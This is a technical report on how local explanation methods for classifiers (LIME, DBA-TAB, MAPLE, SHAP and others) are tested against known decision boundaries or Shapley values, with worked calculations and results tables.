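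They first used the half-moons data (Moons) with a support vector machine that classified 98% of the test points correctly. Averaged over all 600 training points, the distance was 0.67 for DBA-TAB and 0.81 for LIME. Their plot of one case shows LIME's line averaging over a long curved stretch of boundary, much as Laugel and colleagues had found. They also noticed that LIME's weights are biased. Points of the input's own class tend to be nearer to it and so get more weight, which makes the surrogate avoid errors on that class at the expense of the other.

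The second test used four UCI data sets and added MAPLE, which uses a random forest to select an input's neighbours among the training points and fits a linear regression to the model's probabilities at those points. The table gives the average distance to the boundary in standardised units and, in brackets, the share of explanations whose direction never crossed it.

| Data set | Model explained | DBA-TAB | LIME | MAPLE |
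|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | neural network | 0.26 (0%) | 0.30 (0%) | 0.38 (10.1%) |
| Breast Cancer | random forest | 2.03 (0%) | 2.57 (2.2%) | 4.68 (29.3%) |
| Arrhythmia | boosted decision stumps | 1.03 (0%) | 2.92 (9.9%) | 8.92 (5.0%) |
| Accent Recognition | neural network | 0.89 (0%) | 0.99 (0%) | 1.15 (0%) |

LIME is close behind DBA-TAB on Abalone and Accent Recognition and far behind on Arrhythmia. The averages exclude every input for which any method's direction missed the boundary, so they make the methods that missed look better than they are. MAPLE's results on Arrhythmia are the clearest evidence that a surrogate can fit the model's probabilities well and still be a poor guide to changing its decision. MAPLE's surrogate accounted for 94.7% of the variance in those probabilities, the highest share in the test, but the distance to the boundary along its directions was more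 than eight times the distance along DBA-TAB's.

As in the flower test, though, measuring distance favours the boundary method, because DBA-TAB uses distance to choose among 28 candidate directions. This selection probably also partly explains why DBA-TAB always crossed the boundary, since it discards a direction that misses the boundary if another reaches it. Vlassopoulos and colleagues call the result unsurprising because LIME and MAPLE were designed to approximate probabilities around the input. The cosine scores on the flower data are better evidence, because DBA does not use them to choose a direction.

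### c-Eval

A test can also use distance to the boundary to score an explanation without moving the input in the explanation's direction. *c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) freezes the features that an explanation marks as important and looks for the smallest change to the other features that alters the class. If the marked features do matter, that change has to be large.

For the point (1, 1) and the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, the explanation "x₂" scores 1, the step needed when only x₁ can change. The explanation "x₁" scores 0.75, in line with the smaller coefficient on x₁. With nothing frozen, the step is the shortest distance, 0.6. For a flat boundary the three numbers obey a version of Pythagoras' theorem:

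1/0.6² = 1/1² + 1/0.75²

Vu and colleagues used this identity to check whether real image classifiers have nearly flat boundaries near an input. In their examples from three well-known networks, the two sides of the identity were roughly equal. This gives some support for fitting a linear surrogate at the boundary, although a curved boundary could also satisfy the identity.

One advantage of c-Eval as a score is that DBA does not optimise it. But c-Eval discards the weights and keeps only a list of features, and it can compare only lists of similar length, since freezing more features always makes the class harder to change. Scores can also differ very little. On a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, the region that LIME selected scored 0.630 and an arbitrary square in the middle scored 0.615.

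### Neural networks and their gradients

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, reach the boundary view from a different starting point. They argue that for a linear classifier, the normal vector is the only faithful explanation of the class. Other directions may raise the model's score, but they do not describe how it divides the inputs. They then ask how to extend this to neural networks.

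ReLU networks, a common type, are linear inside each of many small regions, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. A standard explanation is the gradient of the output at the input. If the nearest piece of the boundary lies in another region, this gradient can be perpendicular to the extension of a different piece, and that extension may not be part of the actual boundary. Wang and colleagues therefore propose taking the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and call the result a boundary-based saliency map (BSM).

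Wang and colleagues tested the BSM on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. For an ordinary network, 47% of the BSM's total weight fell inside the box, the same as for the plain gradient. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) reached 54%. BIG averages the gradients along the line from the nearest boundary point to the input, so it takes in several nearby pieces of the boundary. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece may not be enough, which counts against the strictest form of the view. The evidence is weak, however, because the network may also rely on the background.

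BIG would also need an adjustment before anyone could score it against known hyperplanes. It multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the boundary point. For a flat boundary, both are parallel to the normal vector, so their product is proportional to the normal vector's squared coefficients. If the normal vector is (3, −4), BIG gives weights proportional to (9, 16), whose cosine similarity with the correct answer is −0.40. The average gradient without the multiplication would score 1.

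For some networks, it may matter less whether the gradient is taken at the input or at the nearest boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient at the input is close to the normal vector of the nearest boundary when that boundary is near and the gradient changes slowly. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two vectors was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs. The distance also shrinks when both vectors get shorter, so these figures don't show how closely their directions agree.

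### Which boundary point is nearest?

All these methods depend on how distance is measured, so changing a feature's units can change which piece of the boundary is nearest. In the earlier example of a class defined by 3x₁ + 4x₂ < 10 and x₁ > 0.5, the vertical line is nearer to the point (1, 1), so the explanation involves only x₁. If x₁ is recorded in units half the size, the vertical line is 1 away and the sloping line is 0.70 away, so the explanation becomes (1.5, 4), which gives x₂ more weight than x₁.

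Standardising the features is a conventional way to choose their units, but those units depend on who is in the data. A few very rich applicants increase the standard deviation of income, which shortens every standardised distance along that feature and may change which piece of the boundary is nearest, even if the classifier stays the same. A standard deviation also doesn't measure effort, and an applicant may find it much easier to pay off a debt than to raise her income by a comparable amount.

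Correlated features are another difficulty. DBA-TAB assumes the user has decorrelated them, but Vlassopoulos and colleagues mention only standardising the features in the four UCI datasets. The Breast Cancer dataset includes the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which can hardly vary independently.

DBA-TAB's search adds its own error because it only checks along lines to training points. This error is harmless if the search ends on the correct flat piece of the boundary, since every point on that piece has the same normal vector. If few training points lie beyond the nearest piece, though, the search may end on another one, and then the error matters. Finding the exact nearest point for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and no practical method guarantees it.

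*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let a bank prove cryptographically that it computed an explanation honestly, without revealing its model. Proving a Growing Spheres search would take too many classifier calls, so the paper's BorderLIME method instead takes fixed steps along a set of random directions, keeps the nearest point of the other class and runs LIME from there. Random directions become inefficient with many features. With 32 features, a typical random direction that leads towards a flat boundary reaches it after about eight times the shortest distance.

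Khadka and colleagues' method, ABLE, uses adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for a small change to an input that alters its class. ABLE scatters 150 points close to the input, pushes each one just across the boundary, and then pushes the result just back again. The resulting pairs bracket the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to them supplies the explanation. Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on 18 neural networks, three for each of six UCI data sets. The best version had higher fidelity than LIME and three LIME variants in 16 of the 18 cases. On average, the most faithful version accounted for 91% of the variance in the network's probabilities and LIME for 50%. But each method was scored on its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was very small, so the averages are not directly comparable. Khadka and colleagues did not compare explanations with known coefficients,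 so whether ABLE recovers a hyperplane better than DBA-TAB is an open question.

Attacks can find closer boundary points than a search along lines to training data can, but the points they find may resemble no real case. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) criticises attack-based explanations because the search passes through many inputs unlike any in the data, and *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) raises the same concern about the point just beyond the boundary. The refused applicant cannot use advice based on an impossible combination of income, age and debt. For this reason, Vlassopoulos and colleagues chose lines to real training points. This only partly solves the problem, because a straight line between two real points can still cross an empty region, such as the gap between the two crescents of the half-moons. A classifier that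 separates its classes cleanly has its boundary in such a gap, where few training points constrain the boundary's direction.

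## The case for explaining the model's output around the input

The refused mortgage applicant cares only about the boundary because the bank told her nothing except its decision. If the bank also used her estimated probability of default to set an interest rate, a change from 0.61 to 0.62 would cost her money, and she would want to know which features move the probability near her application. A doctor will likewise treat a 95% probability of flu differently from a 55% one, although both are on the same side of the boundary.

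On this view, a local explanation should describe how the model's output varies near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues call this local fidelity, meaning that the explanation has to match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". In one of their examples, a classifier sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. A developer looking for this kind of fault needs to know which words affect the output for real messages, whether or not those messages are close to the boundary.

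The boundary may also be far from the input, and different features may matter there. Suppose a model's score is 4 − x₁² − x₂, and the class is +1 when the score is positive. At the input (0.1, 0), a small increase in x₂ lowers the score five times as much as the same increase in x₁. At the nearest boundary point, (1.88, 0.47), x₁ has almost four times as much effect as x₂. An explanation that perfectly described how the output changes around the input would have a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the boundary's normal vector, so a low cosine similarity does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong.

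### A neighbourhood for every explanation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this view a general form. They treat an explanation as a simple function g that approximates the model f over a chosen neighbourhood of the input. With squared error, the best g minimises

E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

where x comes from the neighbourhood. Some methods match the slopes of f and g instead of their values. Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit this description and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error.

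They also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. For any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as big as the worst-case error of the best simple function over the whole input space. That worst-case error is zero if the model is linear, so one explanation can be right everywhere, but no explanation can be right everywhere if the model is far from linear.

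Tests of explanations also use a neighbourhood around the input, and the choice of neighbourhood can change which methods do best. Han and colleagues used several methods to explain 100 predictions of a neural network trained on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization (WHO). They then disturbed the features that each explanation ranked lowest, since this should hardly change the prediction. When they set those features to zero, the methods that work by switching features off did best, together with two that multiply gradients by the input's values. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it did best.

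Scoring explanations against the nearest hyperplane makes a similar choice, because it tests only what happens at the boundary. That choice is still reasonable given the theorem, since somebody who wants to change a decision needs to know about the boundary. But the theorem does mean that a method built for another neighbourhood can score badly on this test even if it succeeds at its own task.

### How LIME takes its sample

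LIME fits its linear function g to the model's outputs by weighted least squares. It minimises the sum over all artificial inputs z of

π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−‖z − x₀‖²/σ²)

where x₀ is the input to be explained and σ sets how quickly the weight π(z) falls with distance. The output f(z) may be a probability or simply 0 or 1.

For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues generate z by deleting words or greying out patches. Their paper doesn't specify how to sample continuous features in a table, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues followed the LIME software, which samples from a normal distribution fitted to the whole data set. They used 500 points and set σ to the software's default, 0.75√d, where d is the number of features.

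Only the weights make the fit local. Multiplying a normal distribution by these weights produces another normal distribution, centred between the data's mean and the input. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the formula. For standardised features, and with ν² = σ²/2, the centre is x₀/(1 + ν²) and each feature's variance is ν²/(1 + ν²).

For the five flower parameters, σ² is 0.5625 × 5 = 2.81 and ν² is 1.41. The weighted sample then has its centre at 0.42x₀ and a standard deviation of 0.76, so it is centred closer to the average flower than to the flower being explained. The table gives the centre and standard deviation for other experiments in the 2020 paper. These figures were calculated for this report from the formula and the paper's settings, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues did not publish them.

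| Experiment | Features or latent coordinates | Centre of the weighted sample, as a fraction of the input | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Tabular flowers | 5 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Celebrity faces | 100 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The unweighted data have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 coordinates, LIME at its default width is hardly local, because it fits almost the same region for every input. This supports the complaint of Laugel and colleagues that LIME favours features that matter across the whole data set. The fault is in the default width, though, not in the aim of describing the output near the input.

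### What LIME returns for a yes-or-no classifier

In the weighted sample, the features are uncorrelated and each has the same variance, s². With enough points, the least-squares coefficient of feature j is therefore the covariance of x_j with f(x), divided by s². For a normal distribution, a standard identity called Stein's lemma makes this ratio equal to the average slope of f in feature j. The whole vector of coefficients is the average gradient over the sample:

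b = E[∇f(x)]

Han and colleagues cite a proof of the same equivalence for C-LIME and SmoothGrad. C-LIME fits a linear function to points drawn from a normal distribution around the input, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over such points.

A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the boundary, where the output jumps. All of LIME's coefficients then come from the boundary. Suppose the output is 1 on one side of a single hyperplane, and n is the hyperplane's normal vector, scaled to length one and pointing to that side. The average gradient is

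b = p·n, with p = exp(−δ²/2s²) / (s√(2π))

where δ is the distance from the centre of the weighted sample to the hyperplane. The number p is the density of the sample at the hyperplane. Moving the input changes p and so the length of b, but b always points along n. LIME therefore scores 1, apart from sampling noise.

The same is true if the model outputs probabilities that depend only on one weighted sum of the features. A test with a single flat boundary therefore can't distinguish LIME from a method that searches for the boundary, even if their aims differ.

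Two hyperplanes can separate them. If the output is 1 only when the input is on the right side of both, then

b = p₁q₁n₁ + p₂q₂n₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the sample at the two hyperplanes. Of the sample on the first hyperplane, q₁ is the share that lies on the side of the second where crossing the first changes the class. q₂ is defined the same way for the second hyperplane. LIME's explanation is a weighted sum of both normal vectors, and it matches neither unless one of the weights is close to zero.

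The derivation also helps explain LIME's low fidelity. A linear surrogate fits a step badly even when its direction is right. With a single hyperplane through the centre of the sample, a surrogate with exactly the right direction accounts for 64% of the variance in the classes. This falls to 13% if the hyperplane is two standard deviations from the centre. The 33.9% fidelity that Vlassopoulos and colleagues reported for LIME on the tabular flowers is therefore not in itself evidence that the weights were wrong.

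### The average flower

The formula gives LIME's output for any flower in the tabular test, where the model being explained is the class rule itself. The worked example below is another unpublished calculation made for this report, and it assumes a sample large enough to make random error negligible.

The average flower, which is in class A, lies 0.57 from the colour hyperplane and 0.79 from the sepal hyperplane. All its standardised features are zero, so the weighted sample is centred on the flower itself, with a standard deviation of 0.76. The densities at the two hyperplanes are 0.395 and 0.306. Nearly all of the sample on each hyperplane is on the right side of the other, which makes q₁ 0.97 and q₂ 0.96. LIME therefore returns

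b = 0.385n₁ + 0.295n₂

where n₁ belongs to the colour hyperplane and n₂ to the sepal hyperplane. Because the two normal vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.63, b has a similarity of 0.66 with the closest hyperplane, the colour one, and 0.18 with the other.

| Parameter | Colour hyperplane | Sepal hyperplane | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petal length | −0.40 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Petal width | −0.60 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
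| Sepal length | 0 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Sepal width | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | −0.70 | 0 | −0.88 |

(Each column has length one.)

LIME's petal weights are close to zero, as they are when the two normal vectors are added. These weights correctly describe the average output around this flower, because larger petals have opposite effects at the two hyperplanes and those effects nearly cancel. But they are a poor guide to changing the class, since leaving class A along LIME's direction means moving a distance of 0.87, about one and a half times the shortest distance.

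LIME does much better where one hyperplane dominates. A flower with larger petals and a slightly less magenta colour (petal length 0.6, petal width 0.5, colour 0.4, the rest at their means) is 0.05 from the colour hyperplane and 1.63 from the sepal hyperplane. For this flower, LIME's similarity to the colour hyperplane is 0.94. The average flower's similarity of 0.66 happens to be close to the mean of 0.665 that Vlassopoulos and colleagues found for LIME over 50 flowers, but that mean covers flowers with very different scores.

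### Making the sample narrower

A supporter of LIME could reply that the sample was too wide. At a quarter of the default width, LIME's similarity to the colour hyperplane rises to 0.99 for the average flower, because the sepal hyperplane is too far away to have much effect on the fit. With 500 points, though, the weights become so uneven that the fit is about as precise as one from five equally weighted points, even though it has to estimate six numbers. At the default width, the equivalent is about 310 points. LIME would need roughly 33,000 points at the narrower width to match that precision.

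C-LIME avoids this waste by drawing its points close to the input. Even so, only 2.5% of the narrower sample, about 12 points in 500, lies outside class A. For a flower further from the boundary, there might be no such points, and then the surrogate has no slope.

A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 is an awkward test for the output view. Very near the input, the output is usually constant, so there is nothing to explain, and in a wider region it changes only at the boundary. The view makes more sense for a model whose probabilities vary smoothly, because they have a gradient even in a tiny neighbourhood.

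The reader also has to know how large the neighbourhood was. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing about a model's decision function unless one assumes that the function is simple or that the explanation stays the same nearby. This objection applies equally to explanations of the boundary, because a normal vector at one boundary point is of little use if the boundary bends sharply beside it.

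### A heart patient and thirty celebrities

Vlassopoulos and colleagues found a case in real data where the two views led to opposite weights for the same feature. They trained a support vector machine on the UCI heart disease data, using 11 features of 303 patients, and it classified 85% of the test patients correctly. Their boundary method for tabular data, DBA-TAB, gave a large positive weight to one patient's number of major blood vessels, a count from 0 to 3, while LIME gave it a large negative weight. The two explanations agreed on most of the other features.

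Vlassopoulos and colleagues consider both answers possible, because one method explains the boundary and the other explains the probabilities around the patient. They also plotted the model's probability along each explanation's direction, and LIME's direction was much worse at leading to the boundary. The other method's explanation is therefore better for changing the decision, but this doesn't establish that LIME was right about the probabilities near this patient. With 11 features, the centre of LIME's weighted sample is only about a quarter of the way from the average patient to this one, so the negative weight may describe other patients. The gradient of the model's probability at this patient would have settled the question, but Vlassopoulos and colleagues don't report it.

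Such large disagreements were not typical. Over all 303 patients, the average distance to the boundary was 1.18 in DBA-TAB's direction and 1.30 in LIME's.

The two approaches gave nearly the same results on photographs of celebrities. The CelebA data set contains 202,599 faces, each labelled with 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "blond". Vlassopoulos and colleagues trained a network to separate smiling women from everyone else, and it reached 91.5% accuracy on test images. They then explained 30 images in terms of nine attributes, using the image versions of the methods from the flower test. They compared latent distances, as they had for the flowers, and looked at the weights.

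| Method | Latent distance | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DBA-ATT | 2.0 | 97.3% of classes in its own sample |
| LIME-ATT | 2.1 | 32.7% of variance in the network's probabilities |
| CEM-MAF | 2.7 | no surrogate |

DBA-ATT and LIME-ATT both gave large weights to being male and to smiling. Both also indicated that the network was responding to open mouths and blurred pictures, which are not part of the class definition. The two methods nearly tied on distance, which is a good result for LIME-ATT because only DBA-ATT chooses its direction to keep the distance short.

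Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that the network's probabilities near these images rise in a direction roughly perpendicular to the boundary. In that case, explaining the output is equivalent to explaining the boundary. They add that LIME's surrogate may approximate the boundary reasonably well even when it fits the probabilities poorly, which agrees with the calculation above for a single step.

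LIME-ATT's near tie on the faces may instead mean that a single direction works for most of them, since with 100 latent coordinates its weighted sample is almost the same for every face. The GLOBAL baseline, which uses one direction for all images, did badly on the flowers. The researchers did not run it on the faces, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Slopes and contributions

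So far the weights have been slopes, which measure how much the output changes when a feature changes by one unit. Several popular methods instead return contributions, which measure how much a feature's actual value adds to the output. The two can point in quite different directions, even for a linear model.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, Han and colleagues show that gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights w, which are the model's slopes, while methods that switch features off return the contribution w_j x_j for each feature j. For the model 3x₁ + 4x₂ at the point (2, 0.5), the slopes are (3, 4) and the contributions are (6, 2). Their cosine similarity is only 0.82, even though neither method has made an error. Han and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 100 predictions of a linear regression trained on the life expectancy data. They want an explanation to recover a linear model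 exactly, so for continuous features they recommend the methods that return slopes.

Their analysis puts LIME among the methods that switch features off, because Ribeiro and colleagues defined it that way. The version in the flower test is closer to C-LIME. A reader who knows only that "LIME" was tested can't tell which of the two vectors it was meant to produce.

The LIME software's default for tables is a third variant, which divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of training points. Each sampled value then becomes 1 if it falls in the same bin as the input's value and 0 otherwise. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a slightly simplified version and proved that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for each feature is proportional to the model's slope in that feature. Features that the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise.

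However, the factor of proportionality differs between features, because it depends on where the input's bin lies relative to the centre of the weighted sample. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at one input, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the true weights. When they changed the width parameter ν from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, which would reduce the similarity to 0.71. Their formula also implies that the coefficient's sign reverses when the bin is on the low side of the centre. A feature with a positive slope then gets a negative coefficient, because being in that bin lowers the output.

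This variant could therefore fail even a test with one flat boundary. Vlassopoulos and colleagues don't describe any binning in their LIME experiments, so binning probably didn't affect their scores. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to the default software and other kinds of model. For models that divide the input space into cells and output a constant in each, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that could mislead the user.

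### SHAP

SHAP is the best-known method that returns contributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's output as the payoff.

The calculation starts from the model's average output, when none of the input's features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Written as a formula, the contribution of feature j is

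φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of adding up contributions that has three properties. The contributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average. A missing feature gets a contribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this uniqueness holds only for a given v, and that the three properties don't determine which v to use.

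For a linear model with independent features, the formula becomes very simple. Revealing feature j replaces its mean with its actual value, which changes the expected output by the same amount in every order:

φ_j = w_j(x_j − mean_j)

This vector is parallel to w only if every relevant feature differs from its mean by the same amount. For example, the model 3x₁ + 4x₂ outputs 7 at the point (1, 1). If the feature means are 2 and 0.5, its average output is 8. SHAP gives x₁ a contribution of −3, because it is below its mean, and x₂ a contribution of +2. These correctly add up to the difference of −1, but the cosine similarity between (−3, 2) and the true weights (3, 4) is −0.06.

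A tester who scored SHAP against the hyperplane would conclude that the explanation was useless, even though it gives each feature's contribution exactly. For an input at the mean of every feature, SHAP returns only zeros, so the cosine is undefined. If the model is linear, the tester could recover w by dividing each contribution by x_j − mean_j, but this correction isn't guaranteed to work for a nonlinear model. Vlassopoulos and colleagues did not include SHAP in their experiments.

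### Testing against known Shapley values

SHAP needs to be tested against a different ground truth, the true Shapley values. Calculating them requires the model's expected output for every possible set of known features, and real data sets rarely have enough points to estimate all of these expectations. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, a software library of synthetic data in which the distribution of the features is known, so the expectations can be calculated.

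The ground truth comes from the trained model and this known distribution, not from the rule that generated the labels. The score is the Pearson correlation between an explanation's weights and the true Shapley values. This equals their cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. A perfect explanation scores 1, and random weights score about 0.

The table shows three of their tests. In the first, every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5. The other two use synthetic features with the same correlations as a real data set. SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that allows for dependence between features.

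| Method | Nonlinear data, neural network | Simulated wine data, decision tree | Simulated forest fires, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | not reported |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.804 |

The standard deviations over ten trials were mostly below 0.04, so the order of SHAPR, SHAP and LIME looks reliable. MAPLE's score in the first test varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.128. SHAPR and SHAP are designed to estimate Shapley values, so their lead is no more surprising than the boundary method's success against known boundaries.

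Liu and colleagues also scored the same explanations by four other measures. On the nonlinear data, MAPLE scored best on infidelity, which measures how well the weights predict the change in output when noise is added to the features. The method breakDown had the worst correlation with the Shapley values, −0.127, and the best score for monotonicity, which evaluates an explanation's ranking of the features. The monotonicity result means little because all the methods scored between 0.517 and 0.562, and random weights scored 0.525.

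Even the true Shapley values depend on how the tester handles correlated features. When some features are known, the tester can let them change the expected values of the others or treat the others as independent. Liu and colleagues point out that letting them change the expected values can give credit to a feature the model never uses, if it is correlated with one the model does use. They recommend treating the others as independent when explaining why a model refused a loan.

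One XAI-Bench data set would allow a direct test of the output view with cosine similarity. Its label is a weighted sum of the features, with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on when the features add up to more than zero, and the same weights in reverse order otherwise. If a model learned this rule well, the correct slopes near almost any input would be the weights used on that input's side of the boundary. A method that describes the output locally should recover those weights, while one that averages over too wide a region would mix the two sets. None of the five measures that Liu and colleagues used makes this comparison.

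## What the gap between the two similarities shows

Vlassopoulos and colleagues interpret the gap between best-match and closest-hyperplane similarity as a sign that the methods do not always focus on the closest hyperplane. They attribute this to the class B flowers that stay in class B after crossing that hyperplane. If they are right, closest-hyperplane similarity penalizes a method that correctly finds the nearest change of class.

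On the tabular data, the gap was 0.092 for DBA-TAB and 0.108 for LIME. On the pictures, it was 0.067 for DBA-ATT, 0.149 for LIME-ATT, 0.182 for CEM-MAF and 0.051 for GLOBAL. GLOBAL has the smallest gap even though it returns the same vector for every flower, so it can't favour the closest hyperplane. A small gap alone is therefore not evidence that a method is good.

### When the closest line does not change the class

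The problem is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose again that class +1 requires both 3x₁ + 4x₂ < 10 and x₁ > 0.5, with every other point in class −1. Class +1 fills a wedge with its corner at (0.5, 2.125). The normal vectors that point into the wedge are (−0.6, −0.8) for the sloping line and (1, 0) for the vertical line. Their cosine similarity is −0.6, almost the same as for the two flower hyperplanes.

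The point (2, 3.5) is in class −1 because its weighted sum, 20, fails one of the two conditions. The point is 1.5 from the vertical line and 2 from the sloping line. But it already meets the condition x₁ > 0.5, so crossing the closer, vertical line would make it fail both conditions and leave it in class −1. The nearest point where the class changes is (0.8, 1.9), on the sloping line.

A correct explanation of this point, (−0.6, −0.8), has a best-match similarity of 1 but a closest-hyperplane similarity of −0.6. The explanation (1, 0) has a closest-hyperplane similarity of 1, but increasing x₁ alone never moves the point into class +1.

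Two other kinds of point in class −1 have the same problem:

| Point | Distance to sloping line | Distance to vertical line | Nearest change of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3.5) | 2 | 1.5 | on the sloping line, 2 away |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0.5 | at the corner, 1.01 away |
| (0, 3) | 0.4 | 0.5 | at the corner, 1.01 away |

The point (1, 3) fails only the sloping condition, but the nearest point on the sloping line, (0.4, 2.2), is outside the wedge. The point (0, 3) fails both conditions, so it has to cross both lines. For both points, the nearest change of class is where the two lines meet, so neither normal vector is the single right answer.

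Points in class +1 don't have this problem. They leave the class as soon as they break either condition, so crossing the closest line always works.

### How many flowers are affected

Some flowers are in the same situation as the point (2, 3.5). A flower with average petals, a sepal length of 0.4 and a colour of 0.75 is in class B because its colour sum is 0.5445, above the limit of 0.5. In standardised units, it is 0.46 from the colour hyperplane and 0.37 from the sepal hyperplane. It already meets the sepal condition, so it can enter class A only by crossing the colour hyperplane.

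The paper doesn't report how common such flowers are, but the class rule and the uniform ranges determine their frequency. The estimate below and all other figures in this section, except the published averages, are this report's own.

Petal length and petal width enter both conditions only through their sum, so the calculation involves three independent quantities: that sum, the colour and the sepal length. Dividing the amount by which a flower passes or fails each condition by the length of the converted coefficient vector (0.0957 for colour, 0.0786 for sepals) gives its distance from each hyperplane. Integrating over the ranges then gives the share of flowers whose closest hyperplane does not switch the class:

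| Flowers in class B | Share of all flowers |
|---|---|
| Fail only the colour condition, but are closer to the sepal hyperplane | 2.5% |
| Fail only the sepal condition, but are closer to the colour hyperplane | 2.9% |
| Fail both conditions | 0.7% |
| Total | 6.1% |

As a check, the same integration puts 48.4% of all flowers in class A, and the training set had 47.43%.

A perfect boundary method would return the normal vector of the class-switching hyperplane. For most flowers, this hyperplane is also the closest one, so both similarities are 1. For the remaining 6.1%, the other hyperplane is closer, so the best-match similarity is 1 but the closest-hyperplane similarity is −0.63, a difference of 1.63. The expected gap across all flowers is therefore 0.061 × 1.63 = 0.10.

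This treats every affected flower as having one class-switching hyperplane. But for 2.8% of all flowers, the nearest point where the class changes is on the edge where the two hyperplanes meet, as at the corner of the wedge. A method that pointed at the edge for those flowers would have a gap of about 0.08. A perfect method should therefore have a gap between 0.08 and 0.10, and an average closest-hyperplane similarity of about 0.9.

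DBA-TAB scored 0.906 on closest-hyperplane similarity and 0.998 on the other similarity, a gap of 0.092. Under the scoring rule, a method that made no mistakes would also score about 0.906 on closest-hyperplane similarity, which supports the researchers' explanation. DBA-TAB therefore had hardly any room to improve on that score. A method could get closer to 1 only by explaining some class B flowers incorrectly.

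The agreement is limited evidence because it depends on a few flowers. Each flower that DBA-TAB matches to the farther hyperplane adds 1.63/50 = 0.033 to the gap, so a gap of 0.092 corresponds to about three flowers in 50. The expected number is 3.1, but a random sample of 50 has an 87% chance of containing one to five such flowers, which would produce gaps from 0.03 to 0.16. DBA-TAB may also have matched the wrong flowers to the farther hyperplane, because its search runs along lines to training points and can end on that hyperplane by mistake. Such mistakes would add to the gap in the same way.

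### Signed or unsigned cosines

These estimates assume that Vlassopoulos and colleagues kept the sign of the cosine, though they don't say whether they did. Keeping the sign is the usual convention, and *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) follows it, but some testers take the absolute value so that a reversed explanation isn't penalised.

With absolute values, an explanation that matched the farther hyperplane exactly would have a similarity of 0.63 with the closest one. Each such flower would add 0.37 to the total instead of 1.63, and the expected gap for a perfect method would be about 0.02. DBA-TAB's gap of 0.092 would require about 12 of the 50 flowers to match the farther hyperplane. That is very unlikely when the expected number is three, unless DBA-TAB's search often went wrong.

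The researchers might also have kept the signs but used the coefficients as they appear in the class rule, where they are all positive. The colour hyperplane's vector would then point out of class A, and a perfect explanation based on that hyperplane would score −1 against it and −0.63 against the other hyperplane. DBA-TAB's best-match average of 0.998 rules out this possibility.

The similarities are therefore best read as signed cosines, with both normal vectors pointing into class A. This reading also fits the paper's remark that petal length matters in both hyperplanes "but with opposite sign".

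CEM-MAF's weights are the attributes of the altered image minus those of the original, so they point out of the flower's own class. For class A flowers, the weights have to be reversed before they are compared with normal vectors that point into class A. The paper doesn't mention this step, but the researchers probably did it or used an equivalent convention. Otherwise, a perfect explanation of a class A flower would have a closest-hyperplane similarity of −1, and CEM-MAF could hardly have averaged 0.458.

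### What other kinds of method would score

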